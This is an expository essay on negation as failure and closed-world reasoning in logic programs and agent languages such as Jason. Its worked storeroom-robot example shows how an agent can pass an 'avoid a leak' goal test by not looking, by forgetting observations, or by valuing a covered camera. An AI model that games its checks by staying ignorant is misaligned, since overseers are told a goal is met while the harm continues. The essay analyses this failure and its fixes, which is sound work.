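# Negation as failure and "avoid X" goals that an agent can meet by not knowing

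## Closed-world reasoning and the two kinds of "not"

Negation as failure is an inference rule from logic programming, where programs consist of logical facts and rules. Under this rule, a system concludes "not X" when every attempt to derive X has failed. It is related to the broader closed-world assumption, which treats anything that a body of stored knowledge does not entail as false. Databases and planning programs routinely rely on that assumption because people rarely record what isn't the case.

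The rule becomes awkward when it is used to test whether a goal has been met. If an agent, meaning any system that chooses actions to reach goals, is told to avoid X, its goal test might simply check whether "not X" holds. That test passes when X is absent, but it also passes when X is present and the agent has not observed, inferred or recorded it. The agent can therefore pass by not knowing about X. How reliable the test is depends on what "not" means in it and on a usually unstated condition about the agent's knowledge.

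### Why rules alone never prove a negative

A knowledge base is a collection of sentences that a system takes to be true. In the simplest kind, each sentence is either a fact, such as "Huan takes Logic", or a rule of the form "h ← b₁ ∧ b₂", which means that h is true if b₁ and b₂ are both true. Logicians call these facts and rules definite clauses, and the simple statements inside them atoms. To derive an atom, a system can start from the facts and keep applying rules whose conditions it has already established, or work backwards from the atom until it reaches facts.

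Facts and rules alone never yield a negative conclusion. A sentence follows from a knowledge base only if it holds in every situation that makes the whole knowledge base true. One such situation is the one in which every atom is true. All the facts hold there, and *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming* (Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens, 2017) points out that all the rules do too, because the conclusion of every rule is true. The negation of an atom is false in that situation, so it can't follow from the knowledge base. For example, a class list with one name on it, read strictly, doesn't rule out that the whole town attends.

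Two papers in the 1978 volume *Logic and Data Bases* gave rules for treating a statement as false when it cannot be derived. Under Raymond Reiter's closed-world assumption, an atom about named individuals counts as false if the knowledge base does not entail it. *Negation as Failure* (Clark 1978) describes a query-answering program with an added rule that lets it infer not P if every possible proof of P fails.

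Reiter's assumption makes every unprovable atom false, but Apt and Bol (1994) explain in *Logic Programming and Negation* that no general procedure can decide whether an atom is unprovable. Clark's rule therefore makes an atom false only when the search for a proof fails after finitely many steps. If a knowledge base contains only the rule p ← p, the search for a proof of p loops forever, so Clark's rule gives no answer, while Reiter's assumption makes p false.

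### A course list worked through

Poole and Mackworth's textbook of artificial intelligence, in the second of its two sections headed *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, defines an empty course as one in which no student has enrolled. Definite clauses can't express that definition, but negation as failure can. Here is a version of the program with two courses and one student filled in:

```
course(logic).
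course(botany).
takes(huan, logic).
has_student(C)  ← takes(S, C).
empty_course(C) ← course(C) ∧ not has_student(C).
```

Clark justified his rule by pairing each program with a stronger theory, its completion. The completion assumes that the clauses for a predicate cover every way in which the predicate can be true, so each "if" turns into "if and only if", and each "not" in a rule turns into ordinary negation, written ¬:

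```
course(C)       ↔ C = logic ∨ C = botany
takes(S, C)     ↔ S = huan ∧ C = logic
has_student(C)  ↔ there is some S such that takes(S, C)
empty_course(C) ↔ course(C) ∧ ¬has_student(C)
```

The completion implies that Botany is empty. By the second line, Huan is the only person who takes a course, and that course is Logic. The completion also assumes that different names stand for different things, so Botany is not Logic and nobody takes Botany. By the third line, then, Botany has no student. Botany is a course by the first line, so it is an empty course by the fourth.

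The program never writes out the completion. It finds Botany among the courses and starts a separate search for has_student(botany). That search fails because there is no matching entry under "takes", so "not has_student(botany)" succeeds. Clark showed that every negative fact his rule produces also follows from the completion.

The inference depends on the "only if" half of the second line, which nobody typed in. The class list states that Huan takes Logic, but it is an assumption that the list includes every enrolment. This is a very good assumption for a college, because a student enrols by getting onto the list. The classic case is a railway timetable, which lists the connections that exist and indicates the missing ones only by omission, though in principle it could list those too. The textbook's earlier section, also headed *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, makes the same point with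 electrical switches. If users agree to report only the switches that are up, the system may conclude that an unmentioned switch is down. If a switch can also go unmentioned because nobody looked at it, that conclusion has no support.

If we add one fact to the program, takes(karan, botany), the search for a Botany student succeeds, and the system must withdraw its conclusion that Botany is empty. Negation as failure is therefore non-monotonic, unlike classical logic, where whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Apt and Bol give about the smallest possible example, in which a system concludes ¬p from the single rule p ← q but can no longer do so once q is added.

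Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of closed-world reasoning. In the first, the information is complete, as in a timetable, and negative facts are left out only to save space. In the second, the information is incomplete, and the system draws a conclusion it may have to retract. For example, a system told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then has to retract that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin.

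If a goal asks the agent to derive a positive fact from definite clauses, learning more true facts can never undo a success. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, so when the goal test is "not X", learning one more true fact can turn a pass into a fail even though nothing in the world has changed. Learning can't help the agent pass such a test and may make it fail.

### Four statements that are easy to run together

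Much of the difficulty comes from the word "not". Denecker and colleagues show that even specialists read it in two ways, and that the same program can be right on one reading and wrong on the other. Their program has a single rule, P ← not Q. Suppose a man has lost contact with his family after an earthquake, and let Q mean that they are safe and P that he is unhappy. If "not Q" means "he does not know that they are safe", the rule describes him correctly. If it means "they are not safe", the program implies that they have come to harm, because it has no clause for Q, and that may well be untrue. If Q instead means that Lincoln is alive and P that he is dead, the second reading is right and the first is wrong, because whether Lincoln is dead depends on whether he is alive, not on what anyone knows.

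*Not What You Meant* (2026), a test of whether language models can follow a specified meaning of "not", compares negation as failure to the presumption of innocence. The prosecution must prove guilt, and if every attempt fails, the defendant is presumed innocent by default. Under this rule, an acquittal means only that the attempts at proof failed, so the defendant may still have committed the crime.

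Two more pieces of notation help to keep the readings apart. Strong negation, ¬X, is an explicit statement that X is false, which a system has to derive like any other statement. KX means that the agent knows that X is true; in the lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* this covers whatever the agent's information settles, including things the agent has not consciously worked out. With these, four statements come apart:

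| Statement | Notation | What it would take in the course example |
|---|---|---|
| X is false | (a fact about the world) | Nobody takes Botany |
| The agent cannot derive X | not X | A search of the list turns up no Botany student |
| The agent knows that X is false | K¬X | Nobody takes Botany, and the registrar knows it |
| The agent knows whether X is true | KX or K¬X | The registrar knows the answer, whichever it is |

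Knowledge is factive, meaning that an agent can only know what is true. If the registrar knows that nobody takes Botany, then nobody does. Knowing whether anyone takes Botany is a weaker condition, because a registrar who has counted thirty Botany students also meets it. If an agent's goal is to avoid X, knowing that X has happened should not count as meeting that goal, even though the agent then knows whether X has happened.

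"Not X" is weaker still and implies none of the other three. If the agent's knowledge base contains only truths and its rules are sound, "not X" holds whenever X is false. A goal test built on it will then never reject an agent that has avoided X, which may be part of why the test looks adequate, but it can accept an agent that hasn't.

A single rule can use both negations. In a scholarship example that Denecker and colleagues take from Gelfond and Lifschitz, a school interviews a student if it can derive neither that the student is eligible nor that the student is ineligible. The rule's conditions are "not Eligible" and "not ¬Eligible". It picks out exactly the students whose eligibility the school does not know, and it needs both kinds of "not" to do so.

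### When failing to find X shows that X is false

Failure to derive X establishes that X is false if the agent can derive X whenever X is true, which is a completeness condition. If X were true, the agent could derive it, so if the agent can't, X is false. Denecker and colleagues state a stronger version, in which the knowledge base settles every statement of some class as true or false and the inference engine finds every proof that exists. If a search for a proof of such a statement then ends in failure, the statement is guaranteed to be false, and "not" amounts to plain negation.

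The condition can fail because a fact never reached the knowledge base, or because the search doesn't go far enough to find what is already there. *PrologMCP* (2026), a work on connecting language models to the logic programming language Prolog, includes a prompt that illustrates the second case. It instructs the model to treat anything it cannot derive as false, but for a "not" inside a rule, the model is to check only whether the fact appears among those given at the start. If the rules imply that Anne is rough but no initial fact states it, she counts as "not rough" when the other rules are applied, even though a single derivation from the same knowledge base would show that she is rough.

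*Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, 1985) contains the best-known statement of the condition. Moore was trying to work out what kind of reasoning the non-monotonic logics of the time really modelled. His example is his own belief that he has no older brother, which he neither heard from his parents nor inferred from evidence. He believes that "if I did have an older brother I would know about it", and since he knows of none, he concludes that there is none. Moore called this reasoning about one's own beliefs autoepistemic reasoning, and wrote its key premise as P → LP, meaning that if P is true, then I believe P.

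Moore contrasted the autoepistemic argument with a default inference, such as concluding that he is probably an eldest son because he is an MIT graduate and most MIT graduates are eldest sons. The default conclusion is likely but can be false even when its premises are true, whereas the autoepistemic argument is valid. Someone whose parents had kept a first child secret could reason exactly as Moore does and reach a false conclusion, but only because the premise that he would have known about the child was false.

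Moore based his logic on belief rather than knowledge because an agent can inspect its own beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes P will also believe that he knows P, and introspection won't correct him.

Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, object that much of the literature simply assumes premises like Moore's. A program asked whether pigs have wings might reason that if any creature had wings, the program's knowledge would imply it. That is absurd as an assumption about all creatures, and it gives a bad answer for thrips, small insects about which most people know very little. Morbini and Schubert propose restricting the premise to familiar species and major body parts, and stating the restriction explicitly so that others can dispute it.

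Morbini and Schubert's other example is whether a telephone rang in the last ten minutes. "I don't recall it ringing" supports "no" only if the person was within earshot, conscious and able to hear normally throughout. Given those premises explicitly, their program EPILOG returns "no" with probability 1. They concede that the probability should be lower, since a faulty phone may ring too softly and the person may forget a ring.

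Philosophers who study inference from absence have reached a similar but looser requirement. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) require that a person relying on a source has evidence for a statement if and only if it is true, for a high proportion of the statements in question. They build on five conditions from Sanford Goldberg. Several concern the source, which must exist, cover the subject reliably and have had enough time to report. Another, receptivity, requires that the person relying on the source would take in its report.

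Current language models handle the condition unevenly, and their performance seems to depend heavily on whether it is stated explicitly. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta short cases, such as a software service that has passed its tests, may go live if it also has approval, and has no approval on record. Each case came with an explicit instruction to treat missing facts as unknown, as false, or as false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt declares complete (local closed-world information). Where the right answer changes with the instruction, the share of scenarios a model answered correctly under all three instructions ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Scout to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. The stronger models mostly erred on the side of caution, answering "unknown" when the prompt had declared the record complete. When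 the prompt specified which records were complete, four of the six models never treated an incomplete one as complete.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, had models judge for themselves whether the evidence was complete, and the errors were in the opposite direction. If a full index of a conference lists no paper with a certain phrase in its title, a model can answer that there was none. The top twenty results of a keyword search don't justify that answer, and neither does a full index of the main track alone. Models from three families often treated evidence as conclusive when its incompleteness was only implicit, and changes to the prompt mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. Agents at work more often have to make this judgment themselves, since nobody labels their observations "incomplete". Neither study provides much evidence about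 the strongest current models, but Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that applying a stated rule is not the hard part.

An agent that acts can partly choose whether the completeness condition holds. A person who stays beside the telephone would hear it ring, but she can change that by going for a walk or putting in earplugs. Suppose her task is to keep the phone from ringing, and she passes if she has no record of a ring at the end of the afternoon. She would pass if she unplugged the phone, but she would also pass if she went for a walk and it rang while she was out.

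## A storeroom robot that avoids a leak by not looking

A program that checks its own stored beliefs to decide whether it has met a goal can end up in the same position as the person with the telephone. One family of programming languages is designed to check goals this way. Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak in 1996 as a language for agents built from beliefs, goals and plans. Rafael Bordini and Jomi Hübner later developed Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak. Programmers use Jason for robots and teams of software agents.

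### How a Jason agent decides that it has met a goal

A Jason agent has a belief base, which holds facts such as "puddle" and Prolog-like rules for deriving more facts. The agent's sensors or a simulated environment supply most facts about the outside world as short statements called percepts. A plan can also add or delete beliefs as one of its steps. *Jason* (Bordini and Hübner, 2007), the manual for an early version, calls these beliefs "mental notes".

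Jason runs the agent by repeating a cycle, which Williams describes step by step in *The Jason Interpreter*. Jason fetches the current list of percepts, adds any new ones to the belief base, and deletes from it any that are no longer on the list. Each change creates an event. Jason takes one event from the queue and finds the plans the programmer wrote for it. Each plan has a context, a condition that must follow from the agent's beliefs and rules before the plan can apply. Jason picks one plan whose context holds, carries out a single step, and starts again.

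"Not" usually appears in plan contexts. Williams explains in *AgentSpeak and Jason* that it is negation as failure, tested against the agent's beliefs. Jason also has strong negation, written ~leak. The language has no third truth value for uncertainty, so the Jason FAQ recommends testing whether the agent can prove neither "leak" nor "~leak". According to Bordini and Hübner, a programmer can get a closed-world agent just by leaving strong negation out of the program and the percepts.

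In the original AgentSpeak, an agent had achieved a goal once it finished a plan for it, whatever the plan had accomplished. In *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge proposed a stricter kind of goal, the declarative goal. An agent has achieved a declarative goal g only when it believes g. If it already believes g when it adopts the goal, it does nothing. Otherwise it follows a plan whose last step checks whether g is in its belief base, and it abandons the plan early if g appears there sooner. The documentation for Jason still recommends this pattern.

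Checking beliefs is clearly better than assuming that a finished plan worked, but the check is only as reliable as the beliefs. One of the manual's example programs controls a robot that collects garbage on Mars with an unreliable arm. The robot keeps grabbing while it perceives garbage at its position, and it takes the percept's disappearance to mean that the arm has succeeded. This works in the simulation because the environment always reports any garbage at the robot's position. If the sensor cut out after a failed grab, the robot would drive to the incinerator with nothing in its arm.

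### The drum

Suppose a robot looks after a storeroom containing one drum of solvent. (This example is invented, but the program follows Jason's rules.) On any evening, the probability that the drum is leaking at closing time is 0.3. Inspecting the drum takes 2 units of effort. Repairing it takes 5, including mopping up, and always works. The robot's goal is to have no leak at closing time.

The grammar in the 2007 manual doesn't allow a goal to start with "not", so the programmer has to define a belief that holds when the robot can't derive a leak:

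```
leak         :- puddle.
leak_avoided :- not leak.

+closing_time <- !leak_avoided.

+!leak_avoided : leak_avoided.
+!leak_avoided : leak <- repair_drum.
```

The first two lines are rules, with ":-" read as "if". The third makes the robot adopt the goal when closing time arrives. The last two are plans for the goal, each with its context after the colon. If the robot believes "leak_avoided", the plan that applies has no steps, so the robot is finished. If it can derive a leak, it repairs the drum.

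Nothing here sends the robot to inspect the drum, and it can pass without doing so. If the belief base contains no puddle, the robot can't derive a leak, so "not leak" succeeds and "leak_avoided" follows. The result would be the same if the programmer stored the figure of 0.3 as a belief, because the robot can't derive a leak from a 30% chance of one.

| What the robot does | Average cost per evening | Evenings on which it passes | Evenings that end with a leak |
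|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects the drum and repairs any leak | 3.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Inspects the drum and never repairs it | 2 | 70% | 30% |
| Stays away from the drum | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Perceives the puddle but doesn't derive a leak | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Perceives the puddle but loses the belief | 0 | 100% | 30% |

The 3.5 is 2 for the inspection plus 0.3 × 5 for the 30% chance of a repair. The last two rows assume that the robot passes the drum on its ordinary rounds, so seeing the puddle adds nothing to the total. On an evening when the robot sees a puddle, the leak is certain, but the leak rate across all evenings is still 30% because nobody has touched the drum.

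The robot can avoid observing a leak by staying out of the drum's aisle, or by being in the right place with its perception switched off. Jason lets the programmer set how many reasoning cycles pass between rounds of perception, to save time in environments that change slowly. Bordini and Hübner point out that if this number is high enough, perception never happens automatically, and the programmer has to write plans that call for it.

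**Not inferring.** With the program above, the robot can't have "puddle" in its belief base and miss the leak, because Jason tries the rule whenever it evaluates "leak". It could miss the leak if the programmer had replaced the rule with a plan, "+puddle <- +leak", which adds "leak" as a mental note when the robot perceives a puddle. Jason handles one event per cycle, so the puddle event may still be in the queue when Jason looks for a plan for "leak_avoided". If so, the belief base contains "puddle" but not "leak", and the robot passes. The language-model prompt in *PrologMCP* had the same weakness.

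Suppose the robot perceives the puddle at noon and drives on without recording it. If its percepts cover only what is in view, Jason deletes the belief "puddle" once the robot no longer sees the puddle, and by closing time the belief base contains no record of it. Jason does this by default, so a programmer who wants the robot to remember the puddle has to add a mental note. The Mars robot similarly notes the position it must return to after delivering the garbage. A plan can also delete such a note.

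Hübner and colleagues describe a museum-cleaning robot whose program seems open to this last problem. The robot adopts a goal to clean any spot where it perceives waste. When the belief about the waste disappears, it drops the goal as a success, on the assumption that the waste is gone. Under Jason's default update, the belief would also disappear when the waste went out of view, so the robot could count the spot as clean if it turned a corner on its way there.

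### When the agent's own model rules this out

Jason agents are especially prone to this problem because they have no built-in model of what their actions do. An action is a name that Jason passes to the robot's hardware, and its effects reach the belief base only if the robot perceives them or a plan records them. A Jason robot could therefore knock the drum over, fail to look behind it, and still meet its goal of avoiding a leak.

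KGP agents (for Knowledge, Goals and Plan) are different. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) gives each agent a dated record of its observations and of the actions it has carried out or seen others carry out, along with rules about which actions start or end which conditions. The agent's goals use strong negation, as in the paper's example of the goal that a certain box should not be on the table at time 10. To meet the goal ¬leak at closing time, a KGP robot therefore has to derive ¬leak, and failing to derive a leak isn't enough.

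That sounds like a full repair, but negation as failure comes back in the rules for how conditions persist over time. Here they are in simplified form for the drum:

```
holds(¬leak, T)  ← initially(¬leak) ∧ not started(leak, T)
started(leak, T) ← the agent observed a leak before T
started(leak, T) ← a recorded action that causes leaks happened before T
```

Suppose the drum is sound when the storeroom opens at time 0, a seam gives way at time 3, and the storeroom closes at time 10. If the robot never looks, it has no observation of a leak and no record of an action that would cause one. "Not started" therefore succeeds, and the robot derives that the drum is sound at time 10. A step called State Revision then drops the goal as achieved. The robot now has an explicit statement that there is no leak, based only on the lack of a record.

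Now suppose the robot itself drops the drum at time 3 and, under its rules, dropping a drum causes a leak. The action is in its record, so "started" succeeds and the robot can no longer derive ¬leak from the drum's condition at opening time, even if it doesn't look. The same rules apply when it plans, so it can also predict that a plan that includes dropping the drum will end in a leak.

KGP is stricter than Jason in two other respects. If the robot has no information that the drum was ever sound, it can't derive ¬leak, and the goal stays open until the robot repairs the drum or observes that it is sound. A KGP robot also can't meet the goal by forgetting, because none of the eight operations that update its state removes anything from its record.

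The robot can still fail to infer a leak. The persistence rules respond to an observed leak, but they don't provide for the rule that a puddle means a leak. A robot that records a puddle at time 6 would still derive ¬leak at time 10 unless the programmer extended the rules. The design also gives the robot little reason to look. A KGP agent senses a condition when it needs that condition for an action and doesn't know that it holds. It can also check the effects of its own recent actions, and it records information that arrives from the environment unprompted. A goal that already counts as achieved needs no action, so it prompts no sensing. Even if the robot did try to sense the leak, Kakas and colleagues allow a sensor to return no answer, in which case the robot would go on assuming that the drum is sound.

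The general condition is the one from the previous section, that the agent can derive X whenever X is true. A planner meets it within its own model if it starts from a complete description of the world and only its own actions change anything. Every leak that can happen in such a model follows from the starting description and the plan. For the robot to pass with a leaking drum, something has to break that arrangement:

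- An outside event, such as a corroded seam giving way, causes the leak.
- The drum arrived with a crack that the starting description omits.
- The goal test reads a belief base at run time, as in Jason, and the model's predictions never reach it.
- The agent derived the leak, and then a plan or an automatic update deleted the belief.

In a real storeroom, leaks can also come from corroded seams or deliveries that arrive cracked. A planner's model therefore prevents the failure only for harms that the planner causes and has a rule for. That still covers a lot, because many of the things people want an agent to avoid are side effects of its own actions.

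An agent can also keep track of what it hasn't ruled out. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022), in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*, observe that an ordinary Jason agent can reason about what its belief base explicitly contains but doesn't work out what else might be true. Their extension maintains a set of possible worlds and removes those that conflict with the agent's beliefs. In their example, robots in a contest have a map but no coordinates. A robot that perceives an obstacle directly below it can narrow its position to two squares, then query within a plan which directions might lead to its destination.

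In the storeroom, a robot that hasn't looked would have two possible worlds, one with a leak and one without. "Not leak" would still succeed, but so would "possible(leak)", and a programmer could use the second result to send the robot to the drum. But the programmer has to list the possibilities in advance, so a kind of leak that nobody thought of would not count as possible.

### Blind spots and chosen ignorance

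So far the robot has passed by accident. By default, Jason takes the first plan that applies, without comparing the outcomes of the alternatives. If the robot's rounds leave out the drum's aisle, the robot has a blind spot, but nothing in the program steers the robot towards it. Adding the aisle to the rounds would mostly fix the problem, if the robot also remembered what it saw.

Things are different if the robot compares plans by cost and by whether they will pass the goal test. Bordini and Hübner suggest that programmers could label plans with figures such as a chance of success and an expected payoff, and write a function that chooses between plans using those figures. Suppose a programmer does this for the storeroom and estimates the chance of success by counting how often each plan passes the robot's own test. Inspecting and repairing passes every time at an average cost of 3.5, and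 staying out of the aisle passes every time at no cost. The robot will stay out of the aisle because going in might give it a belief that it would then have to remove, at a cost.

One way to tell the two robots apart is to set the cost of inspection to zero. The robot with a blind spot has no reason to refuse a free inspection and will do one if someone adds it to its rounds. The robot that compares costs will refuse, because inspecting still carries a 30% chance of a repair that costs 5, an expected cost of 1.5. For the same reason, if a camera in the aisle reported puddles to this robot, having the camera covered would be worth up to 1.5 to it. An extra sensor therefore helps the first robot but may only give the second another source of information to avoid.

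To meet its goal by not looking, the robot needs some control over what it will observe, a goal test that depends on the resulting beliefs, and a reason to prefer the plan that skips looking. It doesn't need a concept of ignorance.

The choice not to look can also be made outside the robot. Suppose a manager shortens the robot's rounds to save battery and checks after each cut that it still meets its goals. Removing the drum's aisle saves battery and leaves the pass rate at 100%, so the cut seems to have no downside. The robot now has an ordinary blind spot, and it would still look at the drum if looking took no effort. But the blind spot exists because the manager selected for low battery use and a good pass rate, and the same process would probably remove the aisle again if someone put it back.

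### Goals of the form "never leak"

Many avoidance goals cover a whole period. Hübner and colleagues note that designers often think in terms of preventing something from ever becoming true. In agent research, a maintenance goal is a goal to keep a condition true. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, by Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, writes goals that extend over time as formulas of linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of moments. In that notation, "never leak" is □¬leak, meaning that at every moment there is no leak.

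Hübner and colleagues' pattern for maintaining a condition g has two parts. The agent starts by assuming g, and whenever g leaves its belief base, it adopts the goal of restoring it. For the storeroom, the pattern might look like this, with "leak_avoided" now a stored belief instead of the conclusion of a rule:

```
leak_avoided.
+puddle       <- -leak_avoided.
-leak_avoided <- !leak_avoided.
```

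The robot begins the day believing it has avoided a leak, and it keeps that belief until it perceives a puddle. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumption may be wrong, but expect the agent's first perceptions to correct it. They add that a realistic agent would also need plans to prevent trouble, since the pattern only reacts once something has gone wrong.

The pattern handles missing observations differently for positive and negative conditions. Suppose the robot has to keep a door locked and believes that it is locked only while it perceives the lock. If something blocks its view of the lock, the robot loses that belief and goes to lock the door, which may already be locked. With "never leak", a blocked view means that the robot perceives no puddle, so it keeps believing that there is no leak and does nothing, even if the drum is leaking.

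This difference is hard to see in the usual examples of maintenance goals. Hübner and colleagues' museum robot has to keep its battery charged, and *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* mentions the goal of keeping a battery at 10% or more. A robot normally has a gauge that constantly reports its battery level, so it would know if the level were too low, but a drum at the far end of a storeroom has no such gauge to report a leak.

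Each moment that the robot doesn't observe therefore counts as a moment without a leak. If it checks the goal a hundred times a day and can see the drum on only four of those occasions, the other ninety-six checks succeed whatever the drum is doing, as long as the robot hasn't already seen a puddle. It also can't make up for this at the end of the day as easily as it could with the original goal. Inspecting the drum at closing time shows whether it is leaking then, but reveals a leak at noon only if that leak left a trace. A puddle of oil would probably still be there, but a puddle of solvent may have evaporated, in which case a robot that wasn't watching at noon has no way to find out.

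## A bus at a railway crossing: requiring an explicit "no train"

The storeroom robot could pass without looking at the drum because its test was "not leak", which succeeds when the robot has no information. An obvious fix is to require strong negation, so that the robot passes only if it can derive ¬leak. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz added strong negation to logic programs in papers from 1990 and 1991, and the usual example of why it is needed is a school bus at a railway crossing. In *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* (2003), Schweimeier and Schroeder credit the example to John McCarthy and say it was first published in the 1990 paper.

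### Two ways to write the rule

The bus may cross the tracks if no train is approaching. A programmer can write that condition with either negation:

```
cross ← not train
cross ← ¬train
```

If the driver has a long view of empty track and records what she sees, both rules let the bus cross. If a building blocks her view, she has no information about a train, so "not train" succeeds and the first rule still lets the bus cross. The second rule doesn't, because she can't derive ¬train. Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski object in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming* that a rule of the first kind would also let someone cross who "did not bother to look around at all". *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) uses sensors instead of a driver's observations. If the sensors are faulty and send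 nothing, the first rule lets the bus cross as if the track were clear.

Real rules for drivers resemble the second version. Under the guidance in the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *10.4 Railroad-highway Crossings*, drivers must not try to cross unless they can see far enough down the track "to know for certain that no trains ...".

Schweimeier and Schroeder also compare two rules that forbid the bus to cross. The rule "¬cross ← train" forbids crossing when the driver knows of a train, and "¬cross ← not ¬train" forbids it unless she has established that there is none. If the building blocks her view, only the second rule stops the bus. That rule also relies on negation as failure, but here the driver's failure to derive "no train" forbids crossing.

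The negation of classical logic couldn't replace strong negation here because, as Alferes and colleagues point out, it obeys the law of the excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. If an employer's rules are to hire the qualified and reject the unqualified, classical logic implies that every candidate is either hired or rejected, even one whose qualifications are unclear. Strong negation doesn't obey that law, so a program can contain neither "train" nor "¬train". Gelfond and Lifschitz nevertheless called it "classical negation", a name that Alferes and colleagues consider unfortunate.

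### Working out an answer set

To settle what follows from a program with both negations, Gelfond and Lifschitz defined its answer sets. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, quotes their explanation that these are the sets of beliefs a rational agent could hold on the basis of the program. A version of the crossing program by João Leite, which Slota, Baláž and Leite (2014), in *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)*, use as their opening example, is small enough to work through by hand:

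```
cross  ← ¬train
wait   ← train
listen ← not train ∧ not ¬train
```

A literal is an atom or its strong negation, so "train" and "¬train" are both literals. We start with a candidate set of literals, which may not contain both an atom and its strong negation, and test it in three steps:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not L" where L is in the candidate set.
2. Remove the "not" conditions from the rules that are left.
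3. Start from the facts and apply those rules until nothing new follows.

If the result is exactly the candidate set, the candidate is an answer set.

Suppose the driver has no facts about a train and the candidate is {listen}. The candidate contains neither "train" nor "¬train", so step 1 deletes nothing, and step 2 turns the last rule into the plain fact "listen". Nothing supports the conditions of the other two rules, so step 3 yields only "listen". This matches the candidate, so {listen} is an answer set.

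A driver in a hurry might prefer {¬train, cross}. Since this candidate contains ¬train, step 1 deletes the "listen" rule. The other two rules then produce nothing, because no fact or rule yields ¬train. The result is the empty set, so the candidate fails, and the driver can't conclude ¬train just by supposing it.

If the program consisted only of "cross ← not train", the candidate {cross} would pass, because step 2 would remove the rule's only condition and leave "cross" as a fact.

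If the fact ¬train is added to Leite's program, the only answer set is {¬train, cross}. If "train" is added instead, the only answer set is {train, wait}. Adding both facts leaves the program with no answer set, because an answer set cannot contain both. Slota and colleagues describe how this could happen when several sensors report on the same critical condition and one of them malfunctions. Someone then has to find out which sensor is wrong.

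| What the program can derive | Does "not train" hold? | Does "¬train" hold? | Answer to "Is a train coming?" | What the bus does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | No | Unknown | Listens |
| train | No | No | Yes | Waits |
| ¬train | Yes | Yes | No | Crosses |
| Both | No answer set | No answer set | None | Derives no action |

Unless the program can derive both literals, the two negations differ only when it can derive neither, which is what caused the trouble in the storeroom. When both can be derived, a simpler system that looked up ¬train without checking for a contradiction would cross even though one of its sensors had reported a train.

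Whenever ¬train holds, "not train" holds too. Schweimeier and Schroeder call this the coherence principle: if something is known to be false, the program should also assume that it is false. In answer sets, this follows from the ban on contradictions, since a set that contains ¬train can't contain "train". But "not train" can also hold without ¬train, when the program has no information about a train. A goal test that requires ¬X is therefore stricter than one that requires "not X", and it fails agents that would have passed only because they had no information.

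### The storeroom with a stricter test

Here is the storeroom robot's program with the new test, in Jason's notation. The rule that a puddle means a leak is unchanged.

```
leak_avoided :- ~leak.

+!leak_avoided : leak_avoided.
+!leak_avoided : leak <- repair_drum; !leak_avoided.
+!leak_avoided : not leak & not ~leak <- inspect_drum; !leak_avoided.
```

Assume that the robot gains the belief "~leak" when it inspects a sound drum or finishes a repair. If it has no information, it no longer passes, and the last plan sends it to the drum. With the same invented costs as before, the options look like this:

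| What the robot does | Average cost per evening | Passes "not leak" | Passes "¬leak" | Evenings that end with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects the drum and repairs any leak | 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Repairs the drum without inspecting it | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Inspects the drum and never repairs it | 2 | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Stays away from the drum | 0 | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Among these options, a robot looking for the plan that uses the fewest units and always passes would inspect the drum under the new test, whereas it stayed away under the old one. Forgetting a puddle doesn't help it, because losing the belief "puddle" doesn't give it the belief "~leak". Under the old test, having the camera covered was worth up to 1.5 units to the robot, whereas under the new one, a camera that could also confirm a dry floor would be worth 2 units because it would save an inspection.

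But the test still depends on how "~leak" got into the belief base. An agent whose plan only added "~leak" as a mental note would pass every evening without checking the drum, and the drum would still leak on 30% of evenings.

### Where the explicit "no" comes from

Nobody has to add a false note for this to go wrong, because a common and respectable rule has the same effect:

```
¬train ← not train
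```

Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed this rule as the way to write the closed-world assumption for a single predicate. If we add it to Leite's program and supply no facts, {¬train, cross} becomes an answer set. The rule survives step 1 because "train" isn't in the candidate, step 2 turns it into the fact ¬train, and "cross" follows. This is the only answer set, so the bus never listens. Gelfond and Lifschitz noted, in a passage that Lierler quotes, that a program with this rule can use "not p" and "¬p" interchangeably in the conditions of its other rules, so the stricter goal test is now equivalent to the old one.

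Gelfond (2010), in *Personal Perspective on the Development of Logic Programming Based KR Languages*, gives an even smaller example. An agent with the single rule "a ← not b" believes a and is undecided about b. Adding the rule "¬b ← not b" makes the agent believe that b is false, although it has learned nothing about b.

Many programs behave as if they contained such a rule for every atom. In *Two-Valued Logic Programs*, Lifschitz observes that most applications of answer sets don't use the value "unknown", and that many leave out strong negation. Research on language models has a similar gap, where *Not What You Meant* covers only negation as failure and leaves strong negation to future work.

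The closed-world rule is safer with a condition attached. In Schweimeier and Schroeder's full program, the driver concludes ¬train if she has no evidence of a train and is wearing her glasses. The glasses stand in for the completeness condition, since a driver who sees well would probably have noticed a train. They don't help if there is a building in the way, which is the case that Schweimeier and Schroeder used to motivate strong negation. A better rule might be:

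```
¬train ← not train ∧ looked ∧ clear_view
```

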